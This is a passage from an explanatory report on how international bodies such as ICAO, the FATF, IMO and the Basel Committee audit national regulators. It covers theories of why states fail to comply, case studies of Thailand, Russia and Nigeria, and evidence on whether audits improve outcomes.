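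The FATF relies mainly on a common methodology to keep evaluations consistent. According to FATF's *Handout 5th Round Methodology* (2022), the regional bodies, the IMF and the World Bank all use it, and its structure ensures "a level of consistency". FATF's *Consolidated Processes and Procedures for Mutual Evaluations and Follow-Up* (2022) adds that their procedures should in principle be the same or nearly the same. The FATF also advises reading the detailed reports alongside the ratings.

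The plenary debate and the review before publication provide a further check. Reviewers can compare a draft with earlier reports and notice if one team has called a problem moderate when another called a similar problem major. They are less likely to notice if the team misjudged the facts, because they did not take part in the interviews and rely largely on the team's account of the evidence.

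## Do states deviate because they cannot comply or because they choose not to?

An audit finding that Northland has two inspectors for forty airlines does not explain why it has so few. The government may be unable to afford more, or it may prefer not to annoy the airlines. A grant and a training course would help a poor government that wanted inspections, but would change little if the government did not want them. Two articles from the 1990s set out these rival explanations.

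### The case for helping states comply

Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, assume that states generally try to keep their agreements. They admit that nobody can prove either this or the opposite view, that states break agreements whenever it suits them. For example, Iraq respected the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia but invaded Iran and Kuwait, a record that is hard to turn into a rate of compliance. Chayes and Chayes still find their assumption plausible because governments negotiate treaties carefully and need not join one that goes against their interests. Officials also normally follow a rule once it exists, partly because they lack the time to reopen every decision and partly because they accept that the law binds them.

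On this view, most breaches have causes other than bad faith. A rule may be ambiguous, so a government and its critics honestly disagree about what it requires. The large social and economic changes a treaty calls for take time, so a country may look less compliant soon after the treaty begins than it will a few years later. A government may also lack the staff, knowledge or money to comply.

Lack of capacity matters most when a treaty requires a state to control what other people do. Any government can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, but to cut sulphur dioxide emissions it has to pass laws, hire technical staff and make power stations and drivers obey. All four audit schemes deal mainly with obligations of the second kind.

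Chayes and Chayes give the example of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Four years after it was signed, only about half the members had fully reported how much of these chemicals they used. An expert group recognised that most of the others were developing countries that could not report fully without technical help.

Chayes and Chayes recommend clearer rules, better dispute settlement, openness about who complies, and technical and financial help. They have little faith in sanctions, which they consider costly, hard to organise and of doubtful use. They expect a level of compliance that is acceptable given what the treaty is meant to protect, rather than perfect compliance.

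### The case for enforcement

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that compliance is generally high but dispute the reason. They imagine an orchestra that makes very few mistakes at its concerts because it has switched to easier music. A school board member who supports cutting rehearsals counts the mistakes and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. Governments also choose what they will be tested on, and they rarely spend years negotiating rules they expect to break.

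Judging a compliance rate therefore requires knowing how demanding the agreement is. Downs and colleagues call this depth, meaning how far the agreement requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. A state usually gains more by cheating on a deep agreement while the others comply, so deep agreements need stronger penalties.

Suppose that an agreement on bank capital is worth $1 million a year to Northland as long as everyone keeps it, and that Northland could gain an extra $2 million by cheating for one year. Ignoring interest, cheating would lose Northland money if the other states responded by abandoning the agreement for more than two years. A stricter agreement might be worth $2 million a year, but Northland might gain an extra $10 million by cheating. The other states would then have to abandon the agreement for more than five years to make cheating unprofitable.

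Downs and colleagues work through a similar model of two countries that would each charge a 100% tariff without a treaty. Under their assumptions, two periods of retaliation are enough to protect a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5%. Even permanent retaliation cannot protect a cut of more than about 37%.

They read the history of the Montreal Protocol differently from Chayes and Chayes. Most of the cuts in ozone-damaging emissions came before states had ratified the treaty, so complying required little more of them. In world trade, by contrast, governments strengthened enforcement when they agreed to lower barriers further in the 1990s. Until then, a country that lost a trade dispute could veto the ruling. The new rules removed the veto and made permission to retaliate automatic if the loser neither changed its policy nor provided compensation.

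The two sides disagree mainly about how often a state gains by breaking a rule that others keep. If it seldom does, help and clearer rules should be enough to secure compliance, and Downs and colleagues acknowledge that their argument would then fail. They also accept that some deep agreements, such as the arms reductions at the end of the Cold War, have worked with little enforcement, though they suspect that political change in the Soviet Union made those cuts easier than they look.

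### What the audit results suggest

Audits do not record motives, but the two explanations predict different patterns in their results.

| Audit evidence | If states cannot comply | If states choose not to comply |
|---|---|---|
| Countries that deviate | Mostly poor or small ones | Rich ones with strong administrations too |
| Duties they neglect | Those that need skilled staff and money | Those that are costly to influential firms |
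| Typical deviation | Late laws and weak practice | Deliberate exemptions, or selective enforcement |
| Effect of help | Findings close | Little changes |
| Effect of a credible penalty | Little changes without help | Findings close |

Aviation mostly fits the explanation that states cannot comply. States do worst at surveillance and at resolving safety problems, and many cannot keep enough qualified staff. When ICAO compared audit results from 2022 to 2024 with earlier ones, scores had risen in 25 cases, by an average of 11.2 percentage points, and fallen in 17, by an average of 17.0. ICAO does not say why they fell, but governments rarely repeal their aviation laws, so the loss of experienced staff is a more likely reason.

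Shipping shows signs of all three problems that Chayes and Chayes describe: laws that lag behind treaty amendments, vague phrases such as "to the satisfaction of the Administration", and a lack of technical capability. However, the evidence on causes comes mostly from the audited states themselves.

In banking, by contrast, the European Union and the United States departed from the standard deliberately. They had the lawyers and bank supervisors to comply, but fell short of the top grade in 2014, while China and Brazil received it. Governments also watch each other, as the enforcement explanation predicts, and the UK's delay of the final Basel III rules is one example.

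The contrast between aviation and banking comes partly from what the audits examine. Basel assessors compare only legal texts, so they are unlikely to discover a shortage of inspectors that ICAO's auditors would quickly notice.

The money-laundering evaluations provide evidence for both explanations. Weak results in countries with adequate laws may come from a lack of capacity, but the United States made a choice when it exempted domestic companies from reporting their owners.

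A lack of capacity can be a choice too. *When Do Governments Implement Voluntary Codes and Standards?* (Walter, 2004) points out that a government may deliberately underfund the agency that is supposed to apply a standard. If Northland's parliament rejected a request for ten more inspectors because the airlines objected, the auditors would find the same shortage of inspectors as in a country that had run out of money.

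### Mock compliance

A government under pressure from both foreign investors and its own banks can try to satisfy both by adopting the international standard but not applying it strictly. Walter calls this "mock" compliance in *Governing finance* (2008). He studied Indonesia, Malaysia, South Korea and Thailand, which came under intense pressure to adopt international financial standards after the Asian financial crisis of 1997–98.

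In Thailand, for example, the main banks reported an average capital ratio of 13.1% in early 2002, higher than the American average of 12.4%. But the credit rating agency Moody's, which made its own assessment of banks' financial strength, gave Thai banks an average grade of D- and American banks a B, on a scale from A to E.

Much of the difference came from the treatment of bad loans. According to Walter, from April 2000 Thai banks could count a renegotiated bad loan as sound immediately if it met certain criteria, while American banks had to wait for six months of repayments. By reporting fewer bad loans, a Thai bank could set aside less money for losses and show more capital. Thai regulators also let banks use generous valuations of the property that secured their loans.

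Thai Danu Bank was solvent under Thai accounting rules but insolvent under Singapore's. Singapore's regulator required the bank's owner, the Singaporean group DBS, to disclose how its Thai subsidiary would look under Singapore's rules. The subsidiary's bad loans would have been about five times as high.

Incompetence does not fully explain this leniency, because strict rules would have forced the government to close weak banks or rescue them with public money. Walter accepts that leniency may have been the only workable policy for a time. The crisis did less damage to banks in Singapore and Hong Kong, so regulators there were able to comply in substance. They set a minimum capital ratio of 12%, above the international minimum of 8%.

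Walter expects mock compliance to be most common when a standard is expensive for private firms and outsiders cannot easily check whether a country applies it. He puts the standards on bank regulation, accounting and money laundering in this group. The wide gap between laws and results in the FATF's fourth round is consistent with his prediction, but inexperienced or understaffed supervisors could produce the same gap.

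An auditor could learn more by watching how a state responds to an offer of help. Suppose a regional body offers Northland six trained inspectors for free. If Northland accepts them and its inspections increase, the main problem was probably a lack of capacity. If it refuses them, or lets them inspect every airline except the largest, capacity is probably not the main problem.

Mock compliance need not be permanent. Walter put Indonesia's banks among the weakest in the region. Two decades later, the IMF's *Indonesia* (2024), an assessment of the country's bank supervision, found that the financial regulator achieved good baseline supervision, though it still needed more capacity and a stronger framework.

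### Avoiding or softening a bad result

A state that expects a bad audit can try to postpone it. From 2022 to 2024, states had ICAO postpone ten activities in its safety programme, and there were seven more postponements in 2025 alone. The problem is worse in ICAO's parallel audit programme for aviation security, which means protection against hijacking, sabotage and similar attacks. States asked to postpone about 30% of those audits from 2022 to 2024.

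ICAO complains that many requests to postpone audits arrive very late. It often has no time left to prepare an audit of another country, so it cancels the visit and does fewer audits that year. Postponements also disrupt the order of audits, which ICAO sets by risk. If the countries with the most to hide are the most likely to delay, the published results will overstate aviation safety worldwide. But a small authority may have honest reasons for delay, such as an election or the resignation of the only official who knows the files.

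ICAO has tightened its rules in response. A state should now ask for a postponement at least 120 days before the audit. ICAO invites states that ask later to pay any unrecoverable costs, unless the circumstances are exceptional. It also tells all member states which states have postponed and why. It can respond to a postponement with a mandatory information request, followed if appropriate by a significant safety concern (SSC), so a government can no longer count on a postponement to hide a dangerous problem.

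Other states try to influence the result after the audit. EU negotiators persuaded the Basel assessors to take a milder view of the EU's definition of capital. They may have had good evidence or lobbied effectively, and the better grade alone does not show which.

The governments that debate an FATF report in the plenary are evaluated too, so they have a reason to be lenient with each other. Sometimes they also have a reason to be harsh on a rival. In 2021, India's foreign minister, Subrahmanyam Jaishankar, told members of his party that Pakistan was on the grey list because of India. His boast to supporters is weak evidence that India determined the decision, but it does show that a government may treat the list as a tool of foreign policy.

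Assessors can have reasons to soften their criticism. The IMF and the World Bank, which Walter discusses, evaluate countries against financial standards and also lend to them. If they announced that a country's banks were short of capital, they could start a bank run and damage their relations with the government. Walter notes that published reports may omit information that could upset markets and tend to avoid blunt statements. The IMF also leads some evaluations against the FATF's standards, so the same concern could arise there.

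### Russia's double-registered aircraft

The clearest recent case of open refusal comes from aviation. In early 2022 foreign leasing companies owned a large part of Russia's airline fleet. Irish companies alone owned 515 of the aircraft, worth about $10 billion, according to evidence in ICAO's *Infractions of the Convention on International Civil Aviation by the Russian Federation* (2022). The aircraft were registered in Ireland and Bermuda, a British territory, although Russia carried out some of the oversight for Bermuda.

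After Russia invaded Ukraine, the owners demanded their aircraft back. Bermuda suspended the airworthiness certificates because its aviation authority could no longer carry out its responsibilities, FlightGlobal reported. The Canadian Bar Association's *Unlawful Seizure* gives a similar reason for Ireland's decision to withdraw certificates. Without a valid certificate, an aircraft may not fly internationally.

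On 19 March 2022 the Russian government adopted Decree 411, which allowed Russian airlines to register aircraft leased from companies in "unfriendly" countries without proof of removal from their previous register. Under Article 18 of the Chicago Convention, an aircraft cannot be validly registered in more than one state. The rule matters for safety because the state of registry is responsible for an aircraft's airworthiness. Bermuda, where some of the aircraft were already registered, remained legally responsible for them but could not inspect them, while Russia certified them without the legal right to do so.

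Russia's transport minister, Vitaly Savelyev, told the upper house of parliament that Russia would not return the aircraft, because otherwise it "would remain without aviation". He did not blame ambiguity or a lack of staff. He said that Russia had already transferred almost 800 aircraft, but AVweb's *ICAO Tells Russia To Stop Registering Foreign-Owned Airliners* put the number at about 450, and the Canadian Bar Association at more than 350.

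ICAO established the deviation without sending auditors to Russia. Other states reported which aircraft had lost their certificates, and on 18 March ICAO shared this information with governments on a secure website. Ten days later it asked Russia to explain how Russia made sure that aircraft had left their old registers. Russia provided no evidence that they had. On 26 May ICAO's committee decided to confirm an SSC if Russia did not resolve the problem by 15 June. ICAO notified Russia and all other members of the SSC on 15 June.

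Meanwhile the aircraft continued to fly abroad. On 6 June, for example, Aeroflot flew an Airbus A330 from Colombo to Moscow, three months after Bermuda suspended the plane's certificate. On 22 June ICAO's Council voted by a majority to refer the matter to the Assembly and to call on Russia to stop its violations.

Russia rejected the finding. According to The Royal Gazette's *Bermuda, Russia in ‘tug of war’ over aircraft supervision*, Russia argued that Bermuda was the one breaking Article 18 and had to remove the aircraft from its register. Bermuda replied that it would remove them only if the owners asked.

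Russia had 90 days from 15 June to end the double registration, but did not. According to The Insider, a Russian investigative news outlet, ICAO then lowered Russia's airworthiness score to 77.4%, only about five percentage points below the average ICAO later reported for the world in 2024. Someone who saw only the score would not have guessed that Russia had taken over hundreds of aircraft and certified them without authority.

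The SSC was still open at the end of 2024. In September 2026 the head of Russia's aviation agency, Dmitry Yadrov, told journalists that ICAO could not close Russian airspace and could "only recommend", according to *Росавиация* (2026), a report by the Azerbaijani news site Vesti.az. A month later, Euronews' *Russia asks Vietnam for planes as seized Western fleet falls apart* (2026) reported that Russia was looking for replacements for its seized Western aircraft. It needed them because the aircraft had become harder to keep in service, not because it had accepted the audit finding.

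The FATF suspended Russia's membership in February 2023 because of its invasion of Ukraine a year earlier, not because of a bad evaluation. The suspension shut Russia out of the FATF's decisions, but Russia remained bound by the FATF's standards and stayed in the Eurasian Group, its regional body. Suspension is also separate from the grey list. It is therefore weak evidence of how well Russia controls money laundering, and it removes one way for other governments to press Russia about its controls.

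### When a powerful state refuses to correct a finding

Help could not have solved the problem in Russia, which knew the rule and had enough officials to apply it. This leaves open whether an audit is useful once a government has decided to accept the bad result.

An audit can still give other governments facts to act on. ICAO's list showed airport inspectors which aircraft had no valid certificate, so a government that let one land could not easily claim ignorance. ICAO also put the burden of proof on Russia, so Russia could not block the finding by failing to produce evidence or keeping auditors out. An IMO audit would be easier to obstruct, because it cannot begin until the state has signed a memorandum.

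What happens next depends on what the state needs from other states. According to AVweb, Russia was probably pressing Bermuda to remove the aircraft from its register because China had banned double-registered planes. If so, losing access to Chinese airports mattered more to Russia than the wording of ICAO's finding. Russian airlines needed no foreign government's permission to fly domestic routes.

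The EU and the United States were in a stronger position in banking. They are large markets that foreign banks do not want to leave, and their own officials sit on the Committee that approves the grades. The EU could therefore keep its exemption for corporate derivatives after 2014 despite the bad grade.

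## What happens to a state that does badly, and does it then improve?

None of the four auditing bodies can fine a state, ground its airlines or close its banks. ICAO and the Basel Committee publish a warning or a grade, and IMO asks for a corrective action plan. The FATF goes furthest by asking other governments to act against the few countries on its black list. Most of the pressure comes from governments, banks and customers that use the results or carry out similar checks of their own.

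### Limits on foreign airlines

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, started assessing foreign regulators in 1992, seven years before ICAO's regular audits began. The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* describes a visit of about a week by a small team of inspectors and a lawyer. They assess the regulator against ICAO's eight critical elements but only three of its Annexes, on personnel licensing, aircraft operation and airworthiness. The FAA can also skip the visit and rely on other information.

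The FAA puts a country in Category 1 if it meets the standards on all eight elements and in Category 2 if it fails any of them. Northland, the invented country with two inspectors for forty airlines, could score 70% in ICAO's audit and still be in Category 2, because good laws do not make up for missing inspections under the FAA's test.

Airlines from a Category 2 country that already fly to the United States may keep their existing services, under closer inspection, but cannot add any. Airlines that do not yet fly there cannot start. FAA's *IASA Results Definitions* allows one exception, for services flown with an aircraft and crew hired from an airline that a competent authority supervises. The measure therefore mainly affects countries whose airlines want to expand in the United States.

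The European Union bans individual airlines, and it also bans every airline certified by a national regulator it considers too weak. *Kyrgyz Airlines See EU Flight Ban Lifted After Two Decades* (The Times of Central Asia, 2026) reports that 154 airlines remained banned after the June 2026 update of the EU Air Safety List, which also named 16 countries with inadequate oversight.

Airlines on the list can also lose passengers. The European Commission's *Commission updates EU Air Safety List* (2026) cites a survey accompanying the update in which only 8% of Europeans said they would still book with a listed airline. But only 12% check the list before they fly, so most travellers would not know they were booking with a listed airline.

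Kyrgyzstan left the list in that update, after almost 20 years. The EU had banned all its airlines in October 2006, a month after European experts found that the aviation authority lacked the capacity to enforce safety standards. Most of the airlines they inspected held Kyrgyz certificates but had their main business elsewhere. Between December 2025 and February 2026 the authority reassessed every airline, and the number of valid certificates fell from 21 to eight. An EU team visited in March, and by May the authority had closed 19 of the team's 23 observations. The EU lifted the ban although it still found weaknesses in training and document control. Although the ban gave Kyrgyzstan a reason to reform, the country evidently did not treat reform as urgent for most of those 20 years.

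### Thailand from 2015 to 2025

Thailand had more to lose, because air transport and spending by tourists who arrived by air made up about 15.5% of its economy in 2019, according to an internal ICAO evaluation, *Evaluation of the Country Portfolio of Thailand* (Farice and Tayyab, 2024).

ICAO audited Thailand in January 2015 and found serious faults in how its Department of Civil Aviation certified airlines. The country's effective implementation (EI) score was 34.28%, compared with 80% in 2005. The actual decline may be smaller than these scores suggest, because ICAO was only beginning to widen its audits in 2005 and the two scores may cover different subjects.

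Thai Airways said ICAO first gave notice of a significant safety concern (SSC) about Thailand on 13 February 2015, according to ch-aviation's *ICAO officially institutes an SSC against Thailand*. Other governments learned of it in March, and some acted before ICAO announced it publicly. The Jakarta Post's *Thai airlines face scrutiny over safety bans new flights* (2015) reported on 27 March that Japan had blocked new flights from Thailand and that South Korea was considering similar measures. Existing flights could continue, but Thai AirAsia X, NokScoot and Asia Atlantic Airlines had to cancel planned ones. Thai Airways kept its routes but had to accept extra audits and inspections by foreign authorities, which no longer relied on the Thai regulator.

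ICAO put a red flag beside Thailand's name on its website on 18 June. By then Japan had granted a temporary reprieve that let some flights continue. A Thai airline executive told the Bangkok Post that the red flag might lead more countries to impose restrictions (*ICAO red flag clips Thailand's wings*). The FAA reassessed Thailand in July and downgraded it to Category 2 in December. The downgrade had little immediate effect on Thai Airways, which had ended its loss-making American flights shortly before (ch-aviation, *US FAA reinstates Thailand's IASA Category 1*).

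The Thai government responded to the red flag within months. CAAT's *How Thailand lifts the red flag status* (2017), a timeline by the new Civil Aviation Authority of Thailand (CAAT), gives the main steps:

- On 11 September 2015 the government set up a command centre to speed up the work.
- On 1 October it created CAAT as a separate regulator, and moved airports and accident investigation to other bodies.
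- In April 2016 a subsidiary of the British aviation authority began to provide experts. Japan and France also helped.
- In September 2016 CAAT began to re-examine every airline that wanted to fly abroad. Bangkok Airways received the first new certificate in February 2017.
- On 1 September 2017 CAAT suspended the international flights of airlines without a new certificate. Nine airlines had one by then.
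- From 20 to 27 September ICAO sent a validation mission, and on 6 October it removed the red flag.

Thailand took 28 months after the public warning to solve the most dangerous problem. By then, most of its other findings were still open and its score had risen by only about seven points. The table combines figures from Farice and Tayyab, Asian Aviation's *CAAT* (2025) and CAAT's *Thailand's Experience in Preparing for and Undergoing the ICAO USOAP CMA Audit* (2026).

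| Date | Event | Score |
|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Audit that led to the red flag | 34.28% |
| September 2017 | Validation mission on the SSC | 41.18% |
| May 2019 | Further corrections accepted | 65.83% |
| September 2021 | Check of accident investigation | 66.08% |
| January 2022 | ICAO changes its questions | 61.60% |
| August–September 2025 | Full audit | 88.03% |

The FAA did not restore Category 1 until 22 April 2025, so Thai airlines spent more than seven years under American restrictions after ICAO removed its red flag. The FAA had begun a new assessment in November 2024 and made 36 findings, which CAAT had resolved by March 2025, according to CAAT's *Thailand Regains FAA Category 1 Status After Nearly a Decade* (2025). The two verdicts are compatible, since ICAO had confirmed only that one group of urgent problems no longer existed.

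Foreign restrictions probably sped up the reform, because they threatened an industry that much of the economy depended on. Thailand also had money, foreign experts and a government that made reform a priority, so its recovery is weak evidence of what a red flag would achieve in a poorer country with few international flights.

### Inspections and detentions of ships

A ship cannot avoid foreign inspectors for long, because it has to enter foreign ports, where officials can check it under a system called port state control. They normally accept the ship's certificates, but if they have clear grounds to think that its condition does not match the certificates, they can inspect it in detail and detain it until the owner has repaired the faults. Port states also use the results of these inspections to judge the flag states that certified the ships.

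European countries and Canada coordinate their inspections through the Paris Memorandum of Understanding, an agreement between maritime authorities. They have long sorted flag states into white, grey and black lists (unrelated to the FATF's) by the number of detentions over three years. The calculation assumes that 7% of inspections normally end in detention and allows a margin for chance. For a flag whose ships had *n* inspections, the limits are:

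black-list limit = 0.07*n* + 0.5 + 1.645 × √(0.07 × 0.93 × *n*)

white-list limit = 0.07*n* − 0.5 − 1.645 × √(0.07 × 0.93 × *n*)

Suppose inspectors boarded Northland's ships 200 times. At the normal rate, they would have detained 14. The limits are about 20.4 and 7.6, so Northland is on the black list if it had 21 or more detentions, the grey list if it had 8 to 20, and the white list if it had 7 or fewer.

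The flag then affects how often inspectors board a ship, as do the ship's age and type and the records of its managers and the organization that surveyed it. A high-risk ship is due for inspection about every six months, and a low-risk ship only every two or three years. A ship can count as low-risk only if its flag is on the white list and has been through an IMO audit. This gives flag states a direct reason to accept the audit, but port states check only whether it took place, not how well the flag state did.

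If port states detain a ship under a black-listed flag more than twice in three years, they can ban it from the region's ports. Delays and bans cost owners money, and an owner can respond by moving to a better flag, which deprives the old register of its fees. A government that earns much of its income from ship registration will care more about losing those fees than about a finding in an audit report. The pressure is weaker on a register whose ships trade mostly in regions with few inspections. An owner can also move a bad ship from one lax flag to another.

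### Grey and black lists

A country on the FATF's grey list has promised to correct its deficiencies under an action plan with deadlines. The black list is for countries with more serious deficiencies that threaten the international financial system. Iran, North Korea and Myanmar were on it in October 2026, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026). The FATF asks all countries to impose countermeasures on Iran and North Korea. For Myanmar it asks only for enhanced due diligence, meaning closer checks on customers and transactions.

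The FATF does not ask for these closer checks on grey-listed countries, but regulators draw banks' attention to both lists. The US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network told American financial institutions to consider the FATF's position on each country when they review their policies.

A bank in a small country usually depends on a correspondent bank, a larger foreign bank that handles its dollar or euro payments. Suppose Northland goes on the grey list. Its largest bank sends payments through a bank in New York, which now asks for more documents about each exporter and spends more on checks. The New York bank may pass on the cost, delay payments, or close the account because Northland brings in too little business. Banks call closing the account "de-risking". No one has ordered the New York bank to do it, and it can hurt companies that have nothing to do with crime.

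Kida and Paetzold (2021) estimated in an IMF working paper, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, that grey-listing reduces capital inflows by 7.6% of GDP on average. For a country with a GDP of $50 billion, this would be $3.8 billion. They used data on 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017, and a machine-learning method to select which of many economic variables to control for.

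The estimate is uncertain because the FATF does not choose countries at random. A government in political trouble may both neglect its money-laundering controls and frighten investors, and a statistical model cannot control for everything that investors notice. *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (Collin, Cook and Soramäki, 2016) used records from SWIFT, the network through which banks send payment instructions. It found that grey-listed countries received up to 7–10% fewer payments from abroad, while the number they sent did not change. Both results suggest that grey-listing hurts a country financially, but they can't be compared directly because one counts payments and the other measures the value of investment and lending.

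To leave the grey list, a country must complete its plan and satisfy a visiting team. According to the FATF, Algeria and Namibia did so in June 2026, when Iraq and Bosnia and Herzegovina joined the list. Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco left in October. Ghosh and Strohecker (2026) reported in *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'* that the FATF kept Vietnam on the list and warned it about slow reform.

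### Publication and peer pressure in banking

A bad grade from the Basel Committee has no comparable consequences. The country keeps its seat, its banks keep their foreign licences, and the Committee has no list of countries whose banks other supervisors should treat differently. It publishes the report and later asks the country what it has done about the deviations. Investors could in principle demand a higher return from banks whose capital ratios look stronger because of the deviations, but they would have to work out the size of the effect at each bank themselves.

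The Committee has more influence before it publishes an assessment, while the government can still correct its rules in time for the grade. Switzerland, China and Brazil amended their capital rules during their assessments in 2013, and all three received the top grade. The timing is good evidence that the assessments caused at least some of these changes, since the governments were amending the clauses under examination. A country's final grade therefore does not show the programme's full effect, because it leaves out deviations corrected during the assessment.

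These amendments were mostly technical, and regulators could make them without a political fight. The European Union and the United States kept the deviations that mattered most to them in 2014. Peer pressure seems to work best on clauses that no domestic group will defend.

### How much do results improve?

ICAO has the broadest evidence of change. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme* compares each state's latest audit with the one before, for audits between 2014 and 2024, and leaves out states that had only one. Scores rose in 50 cases, by an average of 20.76 percentage points, and fell in 39, by an average of 15.34. The mean change is:

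(50 × 20.76 − 39 × 15.34) ÷ 89 = +4.94 points

ICAO concludes that states tend to improve with each audit, but many individual scores rose or fell sharply. In 26 cases the score rose by 15 points or more, and in 21 it fell by 15 or more. More than half of the states therefore had a very different result the second time, and over two in five did worse. A government that relied on another state's old score could easily be wrong about that state's present condition.

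Nigeria is one of the recent successes. It scored 70.12% in an audit in August and September 2023. Its aviation authority then drew up corrective action plans, which ICAO accepted. allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026) reports that the authority sent over 100 flight operations and airworthiness inspectors for training in Italy and the United Arab Emirates, and bought software to automate personnel licensing. After an ICAO validation mission from 15 to 22 April 2026, the score rose to 91.45%, according to Logistafrica's *Nigeria* (2026).

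The gain of 21.33 points came from a validation mission, whereas a new full audit might also have found new faults. Some reforms had not yet taken full effect, since the authority expected its licensing software to be fully in operation only in May, a month after the visit. Nigeria has corrected a large share of its findings, but we won't know whether its inspectors have kept up the work until the next full audit.

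In money laundering, *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (Morse, 2019) compares how soon countries on and off the FATF's lists made the financing of terrorism a crime in the way the FATF requires. Listed countries did so sooner, and the effect was stronger in countries with closer ties to international markets. The second result supports Morse's explanation that governments act because they fear the reaction of banks and investors, and not only because the FATF embarrasses them.

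The passing of a law suits a study like hers because it has a date and outsiders can read the text. But passing a law is also among the easiest things for a government under pressure to do. A parliament can pass a law on terrorist financing in a few weeks, while training prosecutors who can win a case takes years. In the FATF's fourth-round results, far more countries were satisfactory on law than in practice, which is a reason not to read her finding as evidence that less money reached terrorists.

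### Did the audits cause the improvement?

Governments know when auditors are coming and prepare for them. In a 2026 paper, CAAT was unusually open about how it prepared for its 2025 audit. It assembled a folder of evidence for each of ICAO's questions, highlighted the passages that answered the auditors' instructions, translated them into English and rehearsed its staff in mock interviews. During the visit, a command centre handled the auditors' requests.

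Some of this preparation raises a score without making anyone safer. If an inspector had always done a job properly but kept the records in Thai in a drawer, organising them for the auditors would turn a failed question into a satisfactory one. But the preparation also had effects outside the office. The Nation's *CAAT suspends international flights for Nok Air* reports that CAAT stopped the airline's international flights shortly before the audit because the airline had not met safety standards. CAAT warns other countries to stay ready continuously rather than make a short effort before a visit.

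A second difficulty is that audit scores vary partly by chance. Suppose Northland's oversight never changes and deserves a score of 60%. In one audit, the official who knows the files is ill and the auditors give it 50%. In the next, she is back and the score is 60%. Northland appears to have improved by ten points, but only because the official returned. For this reason, states with very low scores will on average rise at the next audit, and states with very high scores will fall. Low scorers also have more easy faults to correct. This is partly why Thailand's rise from 34% is weaker evidence of the audit's effect than it looks.

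Changes to the audit questions add to the uncertainty. Thailand's score fell by about four and a half points in January 2022 when ICAO adopted a new edition of the questions, although Thailand's oversight had not changed.

A better test would compare states that ICAO had audited with similar states it had not. ICAO cannot easily do this, because it chooses states partly by risk and has audited almost all of them at least once. Its comparison of repeat audits has no control group, so it cannot separate the effect of the audit from those of foreign aid, growing wealth or pressure from the FAA and the EU. In Thailand, all of these except perhaps growing wealth were present at the same time.

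Laws have also improved faster than practice, both in ICAO's worldwide averages and in Thailand. Nearly seven years after ICAO removed Thailand's red flag, Farice and Tayyab still recommended special help with licensing, surveillance and resolving safety problems. In the preliminary results of the 2025 audit, Thailand scored 100% for both legislation and organisation, well above its overall score.

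The evidence that audits cause improvement is therefore strongest for specific, visible acts by governments, such as amending a clause during a Basel assessment, passing a law while on the grey list, or re-examining airlines before a validation mission. It is weaker for the everyday quality of supervision, which changes more slowly and for more reasons.

### The cost to poor countries and charities

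The pressure that makes the grey list effective also does harm. If a country is on the list because it cannot afford enough investigators, and the listing reduces investment and makes payments more expensive, its government will have even less money for investigators. The listing also hurts people who have no say in the matter, such as families that rely on money from relatives abroad.

Charities have a similar problem, because they often send money to countries at war or with weak governments, which banks regard as risky. In *Financial Access for U.S. Nonprofits* (2017), a report for the Charity & Security Network, Eckert, Guinane and Hall found that two-thirds of American nonprofits that worked abroad had trouble with banks, such as delayed transfers and requests for extra documents. The figure covers work in all foreign countries and reflects sanctions and American law as well as the FATF's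 standards, so it does not measure the effect of listing.

Governments can also use the standards as an excuse. In *Weaponizing counterterrorism*, Amnesty International (2023) accused India of targeting human rights groups and other critics with laws that it had adopted or tightened partly to satisfy the FATF. An evaluation that gave credit for strict control of charities would have made this easier.

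The FATF replies that its standards call for measures in proportion to risk, and that it does not ask banks to cut off whole countries or classes of customers. In 2021 it began a project on the unintended consequences of its standards, which covered de-risking, financial exclusion and the mistreatment of nonprofits. Several reforms followed:

- In 2023 it revised its Recommendation on nonprofits, so that governments should apply focused measures only to those at real risk of abuse by terrorists.
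- In 2024 it changed how it selects countries for the review that can lead to grey-listing. It now gives priority to its own members, to most high-income countries and to those with financial sectors above $10 billion. It will normally leave out the least developed countries unless they pose a significant risk, and then give them two years instead of one to improve before it considers listing them.
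- In 2025 it changed the Recommendation on risk to encourage simpler checks on low-risk customers.
- In June 2026 it added the United Nations' humanitarian exemption to its Recommendation on terrorist sanctions, so that these do not block money and goods for basic human needs.

The change in how the FATF selects countries is probably the most important for poor states, because it can keep them off the list. It also removes the strongest incentive the FATF gave their governments to reform, so they will need more help to make the same progress. The other reforms depend on banks. A bank that closes a charity's account to save the cost of checking it may be ignoring the FATF's advice, but the FATF cannot make it reopen the account.

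## Do good audit results go with better outcomes?

Auditing a regulator takes officials' time, and a bad result can hurt people who did nothing wrong. Both drawbacks are easier to accept if countries with good results also have fewer air crashes, shipwrecks and bank failures, and less laundered money. Aviation has the best evidence, because ICAO publishes a score for nearly every state and fatal airline crashes are nearly always recorded.

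### Audit scores and air accidents

The nonprofit Flight Safety Foundation (2007) described an ICAO analysis in which regions with weak licensing, surveillance and resolution of safety problems had higher accident rates. At the time, 68% of audited states had no formal programme for checking that airlines followed the rules. Flight Safety Foundation (2010) reported that ICAO's staff had found a statistical relationship between low audit scores and the worst safety records, and that they thought this validated the audits.

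ICAO's *State of Global Aviation Safety* (2011) mentions the same correlation but doesn't give its strength. It also shows that states with more air traffic tend to score higher. This makes the correlation harder to interpret, because countries with a lot of traffic are often rich, with newer aircraft and better airports that would prevent some crashes under any regulator.

In a master's thesis, *International Standardization Compliance in Aviation*, Spence (2013) tested whether wealth explains the pattern. Fatality rates fell as compliance with ICAO's standards rose, and the result was statistically significant regardless of a state's wealth or the size of its commercial aviation. In *International standardization compliance in aviation*, Spence, Fanjoy and colleagues (2015) used a negative binomial regression, which suits counts that are zero for most countries and large for a few. They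 also found that fatalities were related to compliance, and that fatality rates were associated with GDP and population.

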